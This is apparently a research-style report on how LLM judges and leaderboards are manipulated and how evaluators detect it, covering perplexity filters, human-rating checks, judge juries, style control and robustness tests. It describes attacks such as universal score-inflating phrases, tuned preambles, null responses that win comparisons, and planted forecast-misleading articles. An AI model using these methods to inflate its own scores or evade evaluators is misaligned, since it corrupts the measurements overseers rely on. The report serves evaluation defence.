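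Crude attacks can also pass a perplexity filter. Zheng and colleagues built a null response by hand that won 76.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its perplexity stayed below the threshold they had set. Alazraki and colleagues cite this work as evidence that perplexity largely detects such attacks, but it did not detect this one.

Manipulated text can even have an unusually low perplexity. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), researchers planted news articles written by a language model to mislead AI forecasts. The articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for real news. A filter for overly predictable text caught all of them, along with 5% of the real articles. Such a filter could help where a person is supposed to have written the text, but it is no use on a chatbot leaderboard, where language models write all the responses. Attackers can also optimise their text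 to evade a filter. In this experiment, detection fell from 100% to 31% after the researchers adapted the planted articles.

### The claim that perplexity is "fairly effective"

Raina and colleagues, who found the universal phrases, viewed perplexity more favourably as a defence. They copied summaries and dialogue responses and attached a phrase to each copy, so half of the test set was manipulated. They then used Mistral-7B to calculate the perplexity of each whole text, and concluded that perplexity is "fairly effective" at separating the manipulated texts from the originals.

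Their measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are manipulated. Recall is the share of manipulated texts that the filter flags, which is one minus the false negative rate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a balanced set, a filter that flags every response has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, even though it cannot tell manipulated responses from the rest. The team's best F1 scores have to be compared with 0.67 rather than with zero.

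| Text and attribute attacked | Words in phrase | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 2 | 54% | 99% | 0.70 | 85% |
| Summaries, overall quality | 4 | 65% | 81% | 0.72 | 44% |
| Summaries, consistency | 2 | 64% | 79% | 0.71 | 46% |
| Summaries, consistency | 4 | 68% | 82% | 0.74 | 39% |
| Dialogue, overall quality | 2 | 75% | 79% | 0.77 | 26% |
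| Dialogue, overall quality | 4 | 79% | 85% | 0.82 | 23% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 2 | 66% | 84% | 0.74 | 43% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 4 | 75% | 80% | 0.77 | 27% |

The last column, which the paper does not report, is calculated from precision and recall, given that half the texts were clean. For the two-word continuity phrase, the paper prints an F1 of 0.82, which doesn't match its precision and recall, so the table gives the F1 calculated from those two values.

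In the worst case, with an F1 of 0.70, the filter flagged 85% of clean summaries along with nearly all the manipulated ones. The best result still has a false positive rate of 23%. These figures are also favourable to the filter, because the team used the test data to pick the best threshold on each curve. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues more accurately calls the same results "modestly effective".

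The filter that Alazraki and colleagues used did far better against a phrase from the same research, catching 96% at a false positive rate of no more than 5%. The window is a likely reason. F1 is higher for four-word phrases than for two-word ones in every pair, and higher for dialogue than for summaries in most cases. Both patterns would be expected if the surrounding text dilutes the phrase, since a longer phrase makes up more of the response and dialogue responses are usually shorter than summaries. But the two experiments also used different clean texts, and the phrase may be easier to detect in Command R7B's fluent answers than in the older summaries. Nobody has run both filters on the same texts to test which explanation is right.

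### How many clean responses a filter rejects

The RobustJudge study by Li and colleagues measured how often filters reject honest participants' responses. It tested two perplexity filters and a simple LLM detector, which uses one extra call to a language model to decide whether a response is an attack. The task was machine translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Yoruba, in both directions. The combined risk in the table is the average of the percentage of attacks that still succeed and the percentage of clean responses that the filter rejects.

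| Check | Attacks that still succeed | Clean responses accepted | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% |

The perplexity filters more than halve the success of the attacks, but they reject well over half of the clean responses. The LLM detector blocks about as many attacks as the basic perplexity filter does and accepts two-thirds of the clean responses. Li and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance of the defences they tested.

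The first row is not in their table but follows from the reductions in attack success they report. By their measure of combined risk, using no filter is about as good as using the LLM detector and better than using either perplexity filter. The measure gives equal weight to a rejected clean response and a successful attack, which suits an automatic system with no appeal. A false alarm does much less harm when a person reviews the flagged responses. Jain and colleagues recommend using perplexity in this way, as one part of a larger system, because discarding one in ten ordinary requests would be unacceptable.

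The acceptance rates are rough estimates. They varied between translation directions, with standard deviations of 23 to 30 percentage points, and the averages and spreads are consistent with as few as five clean responses per direction. Translation is also a hard case for perplexity, since a scoring model that has learned little Yoruba may assign a low probability to a correct Yoruba sentence. An evaluator who grades only English answers might reject far fewer clean responses. The windowed filter used windows of five sentences, so its 40% can't be compared with the result for ten-token windows on MT-Bench.

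The attack figures, by contrast, may be too optimistic, because none of the attacks in the study accounted for the filters. An LLM detector is also vulnerable in principle, because it receives the same text as the judge and an instruction hidden in a response could mislead both.

### What a single flag is worth

Suppose 1 response in 100 is manipulated, and the evaluator uses the windowed filter with the rates that Alazraki and colleagues measured. They did not do this calculation, which assumes a false positive rate of exactly 5%.

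In 10,000 responses, 100 are manipulated and 9,900 are clean. The filter wrongly flags 495 of the clean ones.

- If the 100 come from tuned preambles, the filter flags 10 of them. A flag is then correct in 10 cases out of 505, or about 2%.
- If the 100 contain the universal phrase, the filter flags 96 of them. A flag is then correct in 96 cases out of 591, or about 16%.

A flag therefore raises the probability of a tuned preamble from 1% to 2%, which is too little to act on. For the universal phrase, a flag is still wrong five times out of six, but it gives a reviewer good reason to look, and the strange words are easy to spot.

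Readers' labels do worse under the same assumption because of their higher false positive rate. A label of "attacked" would be correct about 1% of the time for tuned preambles and 8% for the universal phrase. The 8% figure understates the practical value of a human check, because a reader can point to the four words that caused suspicion and a colleague can confirm them. Readers who suspect a tuned preamble have no similar evidence to show a colleague.

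### Counting flags across a whole submission

A tuned preamble affects every answer, so the evaluator can count flags over the whole submission. This calculation is also not from the paper. It again uses the measured rates, and it assumes that a flag on one response doesn't make a flag on another more likely.

At a 5% flag rate for clean responses, the filter would flag about 8 of a model's 160 MT-Bench responses. At the 10% rate for responses generated with tuned preambles, it would flag about 16. A clean submission would produce 16 or more flags only about 0.7% of the time.

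A workable rule might treat a submission with 14 or more flags as suspicious. It would misclassify about 3% of clean submissions and catch about three-quarters of those with tuned preambles. The real error rates would probably be somewhat worse, because MT-Bench questions come in pairs and the filter may well flag two answers from the same conversation together.

Counting the responses that human readers flag does not reliably reveal tuned preambles in a sample of 160. At rates of 12% for clean responses and 14% for responses from tuned preambles, readers would flag about 19 and 22 out of 160 respectively, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To detect a gap that small four times out of five, an evaluator would need roughly 2,200 labelled responses, even if they knew exactly how often readers flag clean ones.

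The calculation for the filter depends heavily on how often it flags clean responses. If it flagged 8% of a model's clean responses instead of 5%, a count of 16 or more would occur by chance in about one clean submission in five. At 10%, 16 flags would be the expected number.

Such variation is realistic. Jain and colleagues found that between 2% and 16% of ordinary requests were flagged, depending on the scoring model. At those rates, 160 texts with no manipulation would produce 4 to 26 flags. An evaluator can hold the scoring model fixed, but candidate models also differ in how predictably they write.

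Alazraki and colleagues knew the clean rate because they set the threshold on Command R7B's plain answers to the same questions. An evaluator who receives only the submitted responses doesn't have those answers, and another model's rate is not a safe substitute. An evaluator who obtained the plain answers, perhaps through an audit, could also compare layout directly, for example by counting headings. That might be a more sensitive test than perplexity, since the preambles are known to change layout. A difference would show that the instructions had changed the answers, though an honest request for clear structure could have the same effect.

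## Checking the judge's scores against independent measures of quality

Manipulation raises a score without a matching rise in quality, even when the text of the answers shows no sign of it. An evaluator can therefore check the rise against a trusted reference, such as an answer key or blind human ratings, instead of searching the text for traces. The same check works for an edited response, a tuned preamble or a reworded rubric. It takes more resources than running a filter, and it is only as reliable as the reference.

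### Tuned preambles against an answer key and human raters

Alazraki and colleagues ran two such checks on their own method. The first used the mathematics and reasoning questions, which have known answers. Across the three candidate models, 45.9% of final answers were correct without tuned preambles and 44.2% with them. Yet the judge's average mathematics score for Command R7B rose from 3.43 to 6.51.

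The researchers suspect that clearer layout alone explains the higher scores, but they did not test this directly, for instance by adding similar headings to the plain answers and having the judge score them again.

The accuracy figures also pool three models and two subjects, whereas the jump in the judge's score is for one model in one subject. Command R7B may have answered more questions correctly while the other two models answered fewer. But if Command R7B's accuracy had risen by 15 points, the accuracy of the other two would have had to fall by about 10 points on average. A fair grader might also give some credit for clearer working in a mathematics response, not only for the final answer.

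The second check avoids both problems because it uses whole responses, all from Command R7B. Machine-learning experts rated the responses from 1 to 10 and labelled them poor, fair or good, without knowing which came from tuned preambles.

| Command R7B's answers | Poor | Fair | Good | Mean human rating | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 50 | 118 | 6.22 | 7.29 |
| Tuned preamble | 73 | 54 | 113 | 6.24 | 7.93 |

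The judge scored the plain answers 1.07 points higher than the experts did, and the other answers 1.69 points higher. Its scores rose by 0.64 points from the plain answers to the others, while the experts' ratings rose by only 0.02.

The experts' rankings of the answers were similar, with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical. But each average rests on 240 ratings, so the difference between the averages has a margin of error of roughly half a point if ratings vary as widely as the labels suggest. A real improvement of 0.64 points is therefore unlikely, but 0.3 points is possible. Nobody rated the answers from Command R or Llama 3.1 70B, so pooled accuracy is the only independent evidence for those models.

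### Subtracting the change in quality

In the RobustJudge study, Li and colleagues turn this comparison into a single number, the improved score difference rate. For each case, they calculate the excess described earlier by dividing the change in the judge's score by ten and subtracting the change in a separate measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1. The rate is the average excess over all cases.

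Suppose a judge scores a poor translation 4 out of 10 and an edited version 7, a rise of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit also corrected one word, which raised the translation's similarity to a reference from 0.40 to 0.45. The excess is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, or 2.5 points that the gain in similarity doesn't account for. If the similarity had risen to 0.70, the excess would be zero.

The subtraction assumes that a change of 0.1 in measured quality deserves one point from the judge. Human ratings on the judge's own scale suit this assumption well. For Command R7B's tuned preambles, the excess is 0.064 − 0.002 = 0.062, the same 0.62 points as before. Automatic measures of quality are harder to put on the judge's scale, and Li's team used a different one for each type of task:

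- For translations and summaries, they used BLEURT, a trained model that measures similarity of meaning to a reference text. On 200 outputs that the team selected by hand, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.868 with human ratings of correctness.
- For code, they used CodeBLEU, which compares wording, program structure and the flow of data. It agreed with human auditors about the direction of change in 44 of 53 pairs where an edit had made the code work less well.
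- For mathematics, they checked the final answer, and for logic they used rule-based checks. Both measures are all or nothing, so they miss partial improvements.

BLEURT's correlation shows that it mostly ranks outputs as people do. A tenth of a BLEURT point may not equal one point from the judge, so the size of an excess is less certain than its direction.

CodeBLEU can also get the direction wrong. In 113 pairs, the edit left the main code intact and the auditors saw no change in how well it worked, but the CodeBLEU score changed in 26 of them. If that score fell, the formula would give an excess even if the judge had correctly left its own score unchanged.

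When no reliable reference exists, Li and colleagues treat quality as unchanged and count the whole rise in the judge's score as manipulation. They call this conservative, but it would also count a real improvement as manipulation. Many chatbot questions have no reliable reference. For example, no reference text can settle how good a travel post about Hawaii is, so an evaluator needs human raters for such questions.

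### How many human ratings are enough

An evaluator with answers from both before and after a suspected manipulation can compare them in pairs. For each question, blind raters score both answers, and the evaluator subtracts the change in the human rating from the change in the judge's score. A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed to detect an average gap g four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level:

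n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ g²

The standard deviation σ measures how much the gap varies from question to question. Alazraki and colleagues do not report it, so the following figures use an assumed value of 2.5 points. The figures are also based on the assumption that people would see no improvement in the answers from Command R and Llama.

| Candidate model | Gap between judge and people | Pairs of ratings needed |
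|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 0.62 | about 130 |
| Command R | 0.35 | about 400 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | about 1,900 |

MT-Bench has 160 questions over its two turns, enough to detect the first gap but not the other two. Hiring more raters for the same answers would reduce rater noise without adding questions. The result also depends heavily on σ, and every number in the last column would roughly double if σ were 3.5 points.

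Large inflation is therefore fairly easy to confirm, but a gap of 0.16 points could change the order of two close competitors and still take too much work to check. Concentrating on one subject can help. The judge's mathematics score for Command R7B rose by about 3 points. If people saw no improvement there, perhaps ten pairs would reveal the gap. An evaluator who picks a subject because its scores look odd should confirm the result on new questions, since one of eight subjects may look odd by chance.

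### Comparing submissions when there is no clean version

A leaderboard operator usually receives one set of answers per model, with no earlier version for comparison. Human raters can still grade those answers, but the gap between the judge's scores and theirs then combines inflation with the judge's usual tendency to score higher than people do. An operator who saw only Command R7B's answers with tuned preambles would find a gap of 1.69 points and could not tell that 1.07 points of it existed before tuning.

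The operator can instead compare submissions by the gap between the judge's scores and those of blind raters. The judge and one pool of raters would grade every model's answers to the same random sample of questions. If four submissions have gaps of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points and a fifth has a gap of 1.7, the fifth model's score is suspicious, even if its answers contain nothing unusual.

A wide gap between the judge's scores and independent measures of quality can arise without manipulation. The judge may favour the style of a particular developer's models, including its own. A judge that gives nearly every answer an 8 or 9 will also inflate weak models' scores more than strong models', so the fairest comparison is with submissions that people rated about equally. This comparison will probably need more ratings than a paired test, because different models fail on different questions. If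 every developer tunes a preamble for the same judge, all the gaps may widen together, so none will stand out.

### A second judge, or a jury of them

Using another language model to check the judge is much cheaper than using a human rater. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a second model read the first judge's reasoning and answer and then give the final verdict. The first judge, Qwen2.5-72B, answered multiple-choice questions that contained misleading cues, such as a claim that experts favoured a wrong option.

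With the expert cue, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 66.5% of the time. A pair of Qwen models reached 74.0%, and Qwen followed by GPT-4o reached 82.8%, so a second judge from another family helped more. But when the cue was the user's own mistaken opinion, adding GPT-4o lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%, while adding Zhipu AI's GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%.

A model's resistance to a cue did not reliably predict how useful it was as a second judge. Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it faced false claims of popularity on its own, but only 40.0% of the time when it reviewed Qwen's answers.

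Using the best single second judge for all four cues raised average accuracy only from 80.5% to 82.4%. Choosing a different second judge for each cue raised it to 88.4%, but an evaluator who doesn't know what kind of manipulation to expect can't make that choice. These cues also point to a wrong answer, which a second judge can reject, while neat headings don't. The preambles tuned on one judge also raised scores from three judges made by two other companies.

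A jury combines the verdicts of several judges in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. They cancel only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The number of independent votes that a jury is worth is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r)

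where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

The nine-judge jury's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. The jury was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury and independent judges, even when given the correct answers.

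*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries of stronger judges on seven sets of graded responses. The jury's median score still did not reliably beat the jury's most accurate member on any of the sets.

These studies measure errors made without manipulation, so a jury may still help against a phrase that misleads only one judge. But it offers little protection against a preference that all the judges share, just as majority voting recovered little when every judge had the same drifted rubric. *JuryProbe* (2026), a method for fact-checking panels, also treats agreement cautiously, sending accepted claims for an evidence check when the risk of a shared error is high.

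### Statistical control for length and style

Instead of adding judges, an evaluator can estimate how the existing judge would have voted if the answers had looked alike. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for length. They fitted a model of the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer to the baseline's:

P(win) = logistic( M + b × tanh(Δ ÷ σ_Δ) + D )

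- M is the difference in strength between the two models.
- Δ is the difference in length between their answers, σ_Δ is its standard deviation, and b measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an extreme difference counts for little more than a large one.
- D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

The logistic function converts the total into a probability. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

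Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% when prompted to be brief to 64.3% when prompted to give detail. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Some of the advantage of length remained for other models. For example, asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its corrected win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%.

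A developer who knows about the length correction can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4's answers and cut all of them to a few characters, except the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. An early version of the correction treated the resulting losses as an effect of shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the length term reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. The null response that won 86.5% of comparisons benefited from the same correction.

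*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, controlled for headers, bold text and lists as well as length. This changed the ranking even though people judge the responses on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

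All these corrections treat the controlled features as adding nothing to quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and that data on past votes cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. A score that falls after style control is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

Style control also corrects only for the features it includes. It hardly reduced the gains from the automatic style edits that Yang's team tested. It might do better against tuned preambles, since headings are among its features, but Alazraki and colleagues did not try it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) more generally treats each bias as misplaced confidence within a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is much longer. Its method corrects for many groups together, so it relies less on a short list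 of features.

### When the labels are expensive or disputed

Evaluators can also have people label a small sample, measure the judge's error rates on it, and use those rates to correct the judge's other verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a sample as essential, and shows that under some conditions this correction gives a more precise result than using the same number of human labels to grade answers directly. However, Kohli cites a proof that no correction can cut the amount of trusted data needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

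The correction can also backfire if the sample comes from different answers. To use invented numbers, suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, it passes 60% of them, and the evaluator can recover the true rate:

(60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 50%

If a manipulation makes the judge pass 50% of wrong answers, the overall pass rate rises to 70%, and the same correction gives (70 − 30) ÷ 60, or 67%. The manipulation adds 10 points to the raw pass rate but 17 points to the corrected one. The labelled sample therefore has to include answers from the submission under suspicion.

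A judge can be much less accurate on unfamiliar material. Jailbreak researchers often use a safety judge to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and so whether an attack has worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels for 6,642 replies, which came from five attacks on four open models. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing.

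These errors changed which attack looked strongest. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply most likely to be harmful according to a judge, so it has many chances to find one that the judge wrongly flags. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

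The study's reference data consists of human labels only for replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, because labelling the far more numerous refusals would have used up the budget. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged replies harmful. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to a difficult selection of replies, and judges would probably do better on a sample that included obvious refusals. The study also didn't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

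The labels contain errors. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies and used a labelling service for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels. Harmless replies were much more common than harmful ones, so even a low error rate on them could produce many false harmful labels. If labellers marked 5% of the harmless replies as harmful, about 270 of the 1,437 harmful labels would be mistakes.

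Researchers also disagree about what the labels should measure. In this study, a reply counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not run. Other researchers argue that counting useless instructions as successful attacks exaggerates the real danger. A judge that correctly applied their standard would look inaccurate when compared with this study's labels.

Ratings of ordinary chatbot answers have similar problems. The original MT-Bench study showed that even experts do not always agree. Kleinkop and colleagues recommend comparing a judge's agreement with people to how well those people agree with each other, where that figure is available.

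Human raters can also share the judge's weaknesses. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and found a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors. Raters who skim may reward the same headings the judge does, so evaluators should ask them to check the facts and the working before scoring.

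## Testing the judge's robustness before relying on it

An evaluator can test a judge before any developer submits a model, using inputs for which the right verdict is obvious. Two identical answers should tie, for example, and a blank answer should not pass. Most of these tests need few human ratings, so they take far less work than having people check every submission.

| Test | Input | What a sound judge does | What failure suggests |
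|---|---|---|---|
| Null response | A blank, a full stop or one fixed text for every question | Gives the lowest score | The score does not depend on the answer |
| Clone | The same answer twice, labelled A and B | Declares a tie | The judge invents preferences |
| Order swap | Two different answers, in both orders | Picks the same answer each time | Position affects the verdict |
| Layout or wording | The same content, presented differently | Keeps the score | Presentation earns points |
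| Damaged answer | A good answer with an error added | Lowers the score | The judge misses real changes in quality |
| Rubric edit | Labelled pairs from the target domain, under the old and new rubrics | Agrees with the labels as often as before | The edit changed the standard |
| Known attack | A poor answer with an attack added | Keeps the score low | Any submitter could use the attack |
| Canary case | A question that no honest system can pass | Fails every system | The answer key has leaked, or the judge accepts anything |

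### Stability without sensitivity

Most of the tests check that a harmless change leaves the verdict alone. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass all of those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two rates:

- Invariance is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

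A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have the reverse. The two scores average 0.5 for both judges, so an evaluator who reports only the average cannot distinguish them from each other or from a mediocre judge that does read the answers.

Chen and colleagues measured invariance and sensitivity for seven judges that had to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for instance from one basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for instance by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings that kept invariance at 90% or more, the judges averaged 94.5% invariance but only 31.9% sensitivity. They missed added confidence 12 percentage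 points more often than added scope.

The researchers used a cutoff to turn the judges' graded scores into verdicts. An edit that lowered a score, but not past the cutoff, counted as missed, so 31.9% may understate how often the edits lowered scores. Even so, a judge this insensitive could easily give full marks to an answer that overstates its case.

High agreement with human labels doesn't show that a judge is robust. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that used only surface features of the text, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Measured agreement also depends heavily on the metric. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.51.

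Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the 84.9% agreement and the κ. If the two verdicts were equally likely, 84.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.70. The reported κ is lower, and it probably includes ties, which the 84.9% leaves out.

The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is correct. An evaluator therefore needs test items from the domain the judge will grade.

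### Null responses and clones

Null tests take little effort because one blank or constant text can serve as the answer to every question. They are worth running because near-empty answers have passed as correct and null models have topped leaderboards. An evaluator should try several nulls, since a judge may reject a blank but accept a colon.

Clone tests show the judge the same answer twice, which removes every difference in content. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) say a judge has "dark current" if it picks a winner between two identical answers. The term refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in total darkness.

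Tests that give the judge two identical answers should count blank pairs separately from ordinary ones. In a preliminary study, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only answers. Pooling these results gives a false preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary answers and 100% for blank ones. If the evaluator's software already rejects blank answers, these failures may not matter.

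For the main study, Usami and colleagues used 102 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The judge compared a good answer first with an identical copy, and then with a worse answer of similar length. The researchers used a neutral rubric and a stricter one, which produced more ties with every judge. They later repeated the test with two more judges. The last two columns count ties as failures, and the lower bound allows for sampling error.

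| Judge | Rubric | Clone preferences out of 102 | Better answer chosen | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 90.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Neutral | 2 | 89.2% | 85.3% |
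| gpt-oss-120B | Strict | 0 | 86.8% | 82.4% |

To pass, a judge needed a lower bound of at least 75% on its rate of picking the better answer, and good evidence that it preferred one clone less than 5% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B with the strict rubric would have passed on the clone test alone, where its result was perfect, but it missed the better answer in 41% of comparisons.

Zero failures do not prove a zero failure rate. If a judge makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is

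upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures across 102 clones, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.9%. An evaluator would need 59 clean results to bring it below 5%. gpt-oss-120B failed twice, which put its bound at 6.0%, so it did not pass under the neutral rubric. Usami and colleagues point out that this means there is too little evidence that the judge is sound, not that it is defective.

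A judge can pass overall and still be weak in one area, as a larger run on 485 questions shows. One version of Qwen3.5-35B met both requirements under both rubrics. But on questions that test precise instruction following, it chose the better answer in only 37.7% of comparisons under the strict rubric and 59.1% under the neutral one. Anyone grading mostly instruction-following tasks should not rely on that overall pass.

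The share of unreadable verdicts needs its own limit. Another judge, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the scoring program was not supposed to accept. The researchers had set a limit of 1%, so they reported no scores for that judge. Such a limit would also have kept Wahi's optimiser from promoting an empty rubric.

### Swapping the order

Norman and colleagues also ran the order test on their 21 judges. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives each position half its verdicts, so its position bias is 0.

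The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, a bias of 0.192 means that the swap changed the verdict for at least 38% of pairs. The share could be higher because a preference for the first position on some pairs cancels a preference for the second on others. A judge could change 30% of its verdicts and still have a measured bias of zero, so an evaluator should also count changed verdicts.

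Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, but their position biases were 0.192 and 0.125. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes output most repeatable, so a strongly biased judge repeated its biased verdicts.

Newer judges can still have the bias. Lukassen and colleagues found little of it in their 2026 judges, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 on MT-Bench, equivalent to at least 17% of pairs.

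In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky response pairs. Swapping the order of the responses changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from four MiniMax models. Adding harmless padding changed 54.7% of verdicts from the smallest judge and about 13% of those from the MiniMax models. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, but upgrading a judge did not reliably improve its accuracy. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

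Taking five votes raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, only from 46.3% to 48.2%. When Qwen3-1.7B debated a stronger model, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points over the first round. Yang and colleagues do not credit this gain to debate, because the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for A and did not record how often this happened.

The order test can also help explain a false preference. Usami and colleagues gave judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders for 58 pairs, so its preferences came almost entirely from order. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 32 pairs, but for 27 others it chose the same answer in both orders. Randomising the order would remove the positional errors on average, but not Qwen's consistent preference for one of two equal answers.

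### Layout and wording

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that automates several of these tests. A language model rewrites responses, and a person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before the judge grades it. The researchers tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on student essays (PERSUADE) and two sets of responses to harmful requests (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The table shows how often the judges gave the expected grade, averaged over all four.

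| Change to the response | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, graded repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The first row weakens Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes generally harm reliability more than wording changes. On PERSUADE, where the judge must match a grade from 1 to 6, the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more harm than layout changes. Only HarmBench fits the conclusion, and the differences are very uncertain because each benchmark has about ten responses. An evaluator who runs such a test should compare each edited response with repeated grades of the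 original.

The last row is more worrying, because the judges missed half of the FORTRESS responses that a model had rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. They did better on records of AI agents at work. When an edit made an agent break the rules, three of the judges detected the violation in 14 of 16 cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 11.

The harness changes only blank lines, extra spaces and indentation, so its layout tests would miss the preference for work with headings that tuned preambles seem to exploit. An evaluator can test for this preference with the MT-Bench triangle question. The correct area is 3, and Command R7B's plain answer was 7. The evaluator keeps every word of the wrong solution and inserts headings such as "Identify the vertices" and "Conclusion", then adds a corrected solution with and without the same headings. The scores below are invented.

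| | Without headings | With headings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (7) | 3 | 6 |
| Correct answer (3) | 8 | 9 |

This judge scores the correct solution higher in both columns, so it can distinguish right from wrong. But headings alone add 3 points to the wrong solution, more than half of what correcting it would add. A sound judge would give nearly equal scores across each row. If all four scores were 6, however, headings would have no effect on the score, but neither would correctness.

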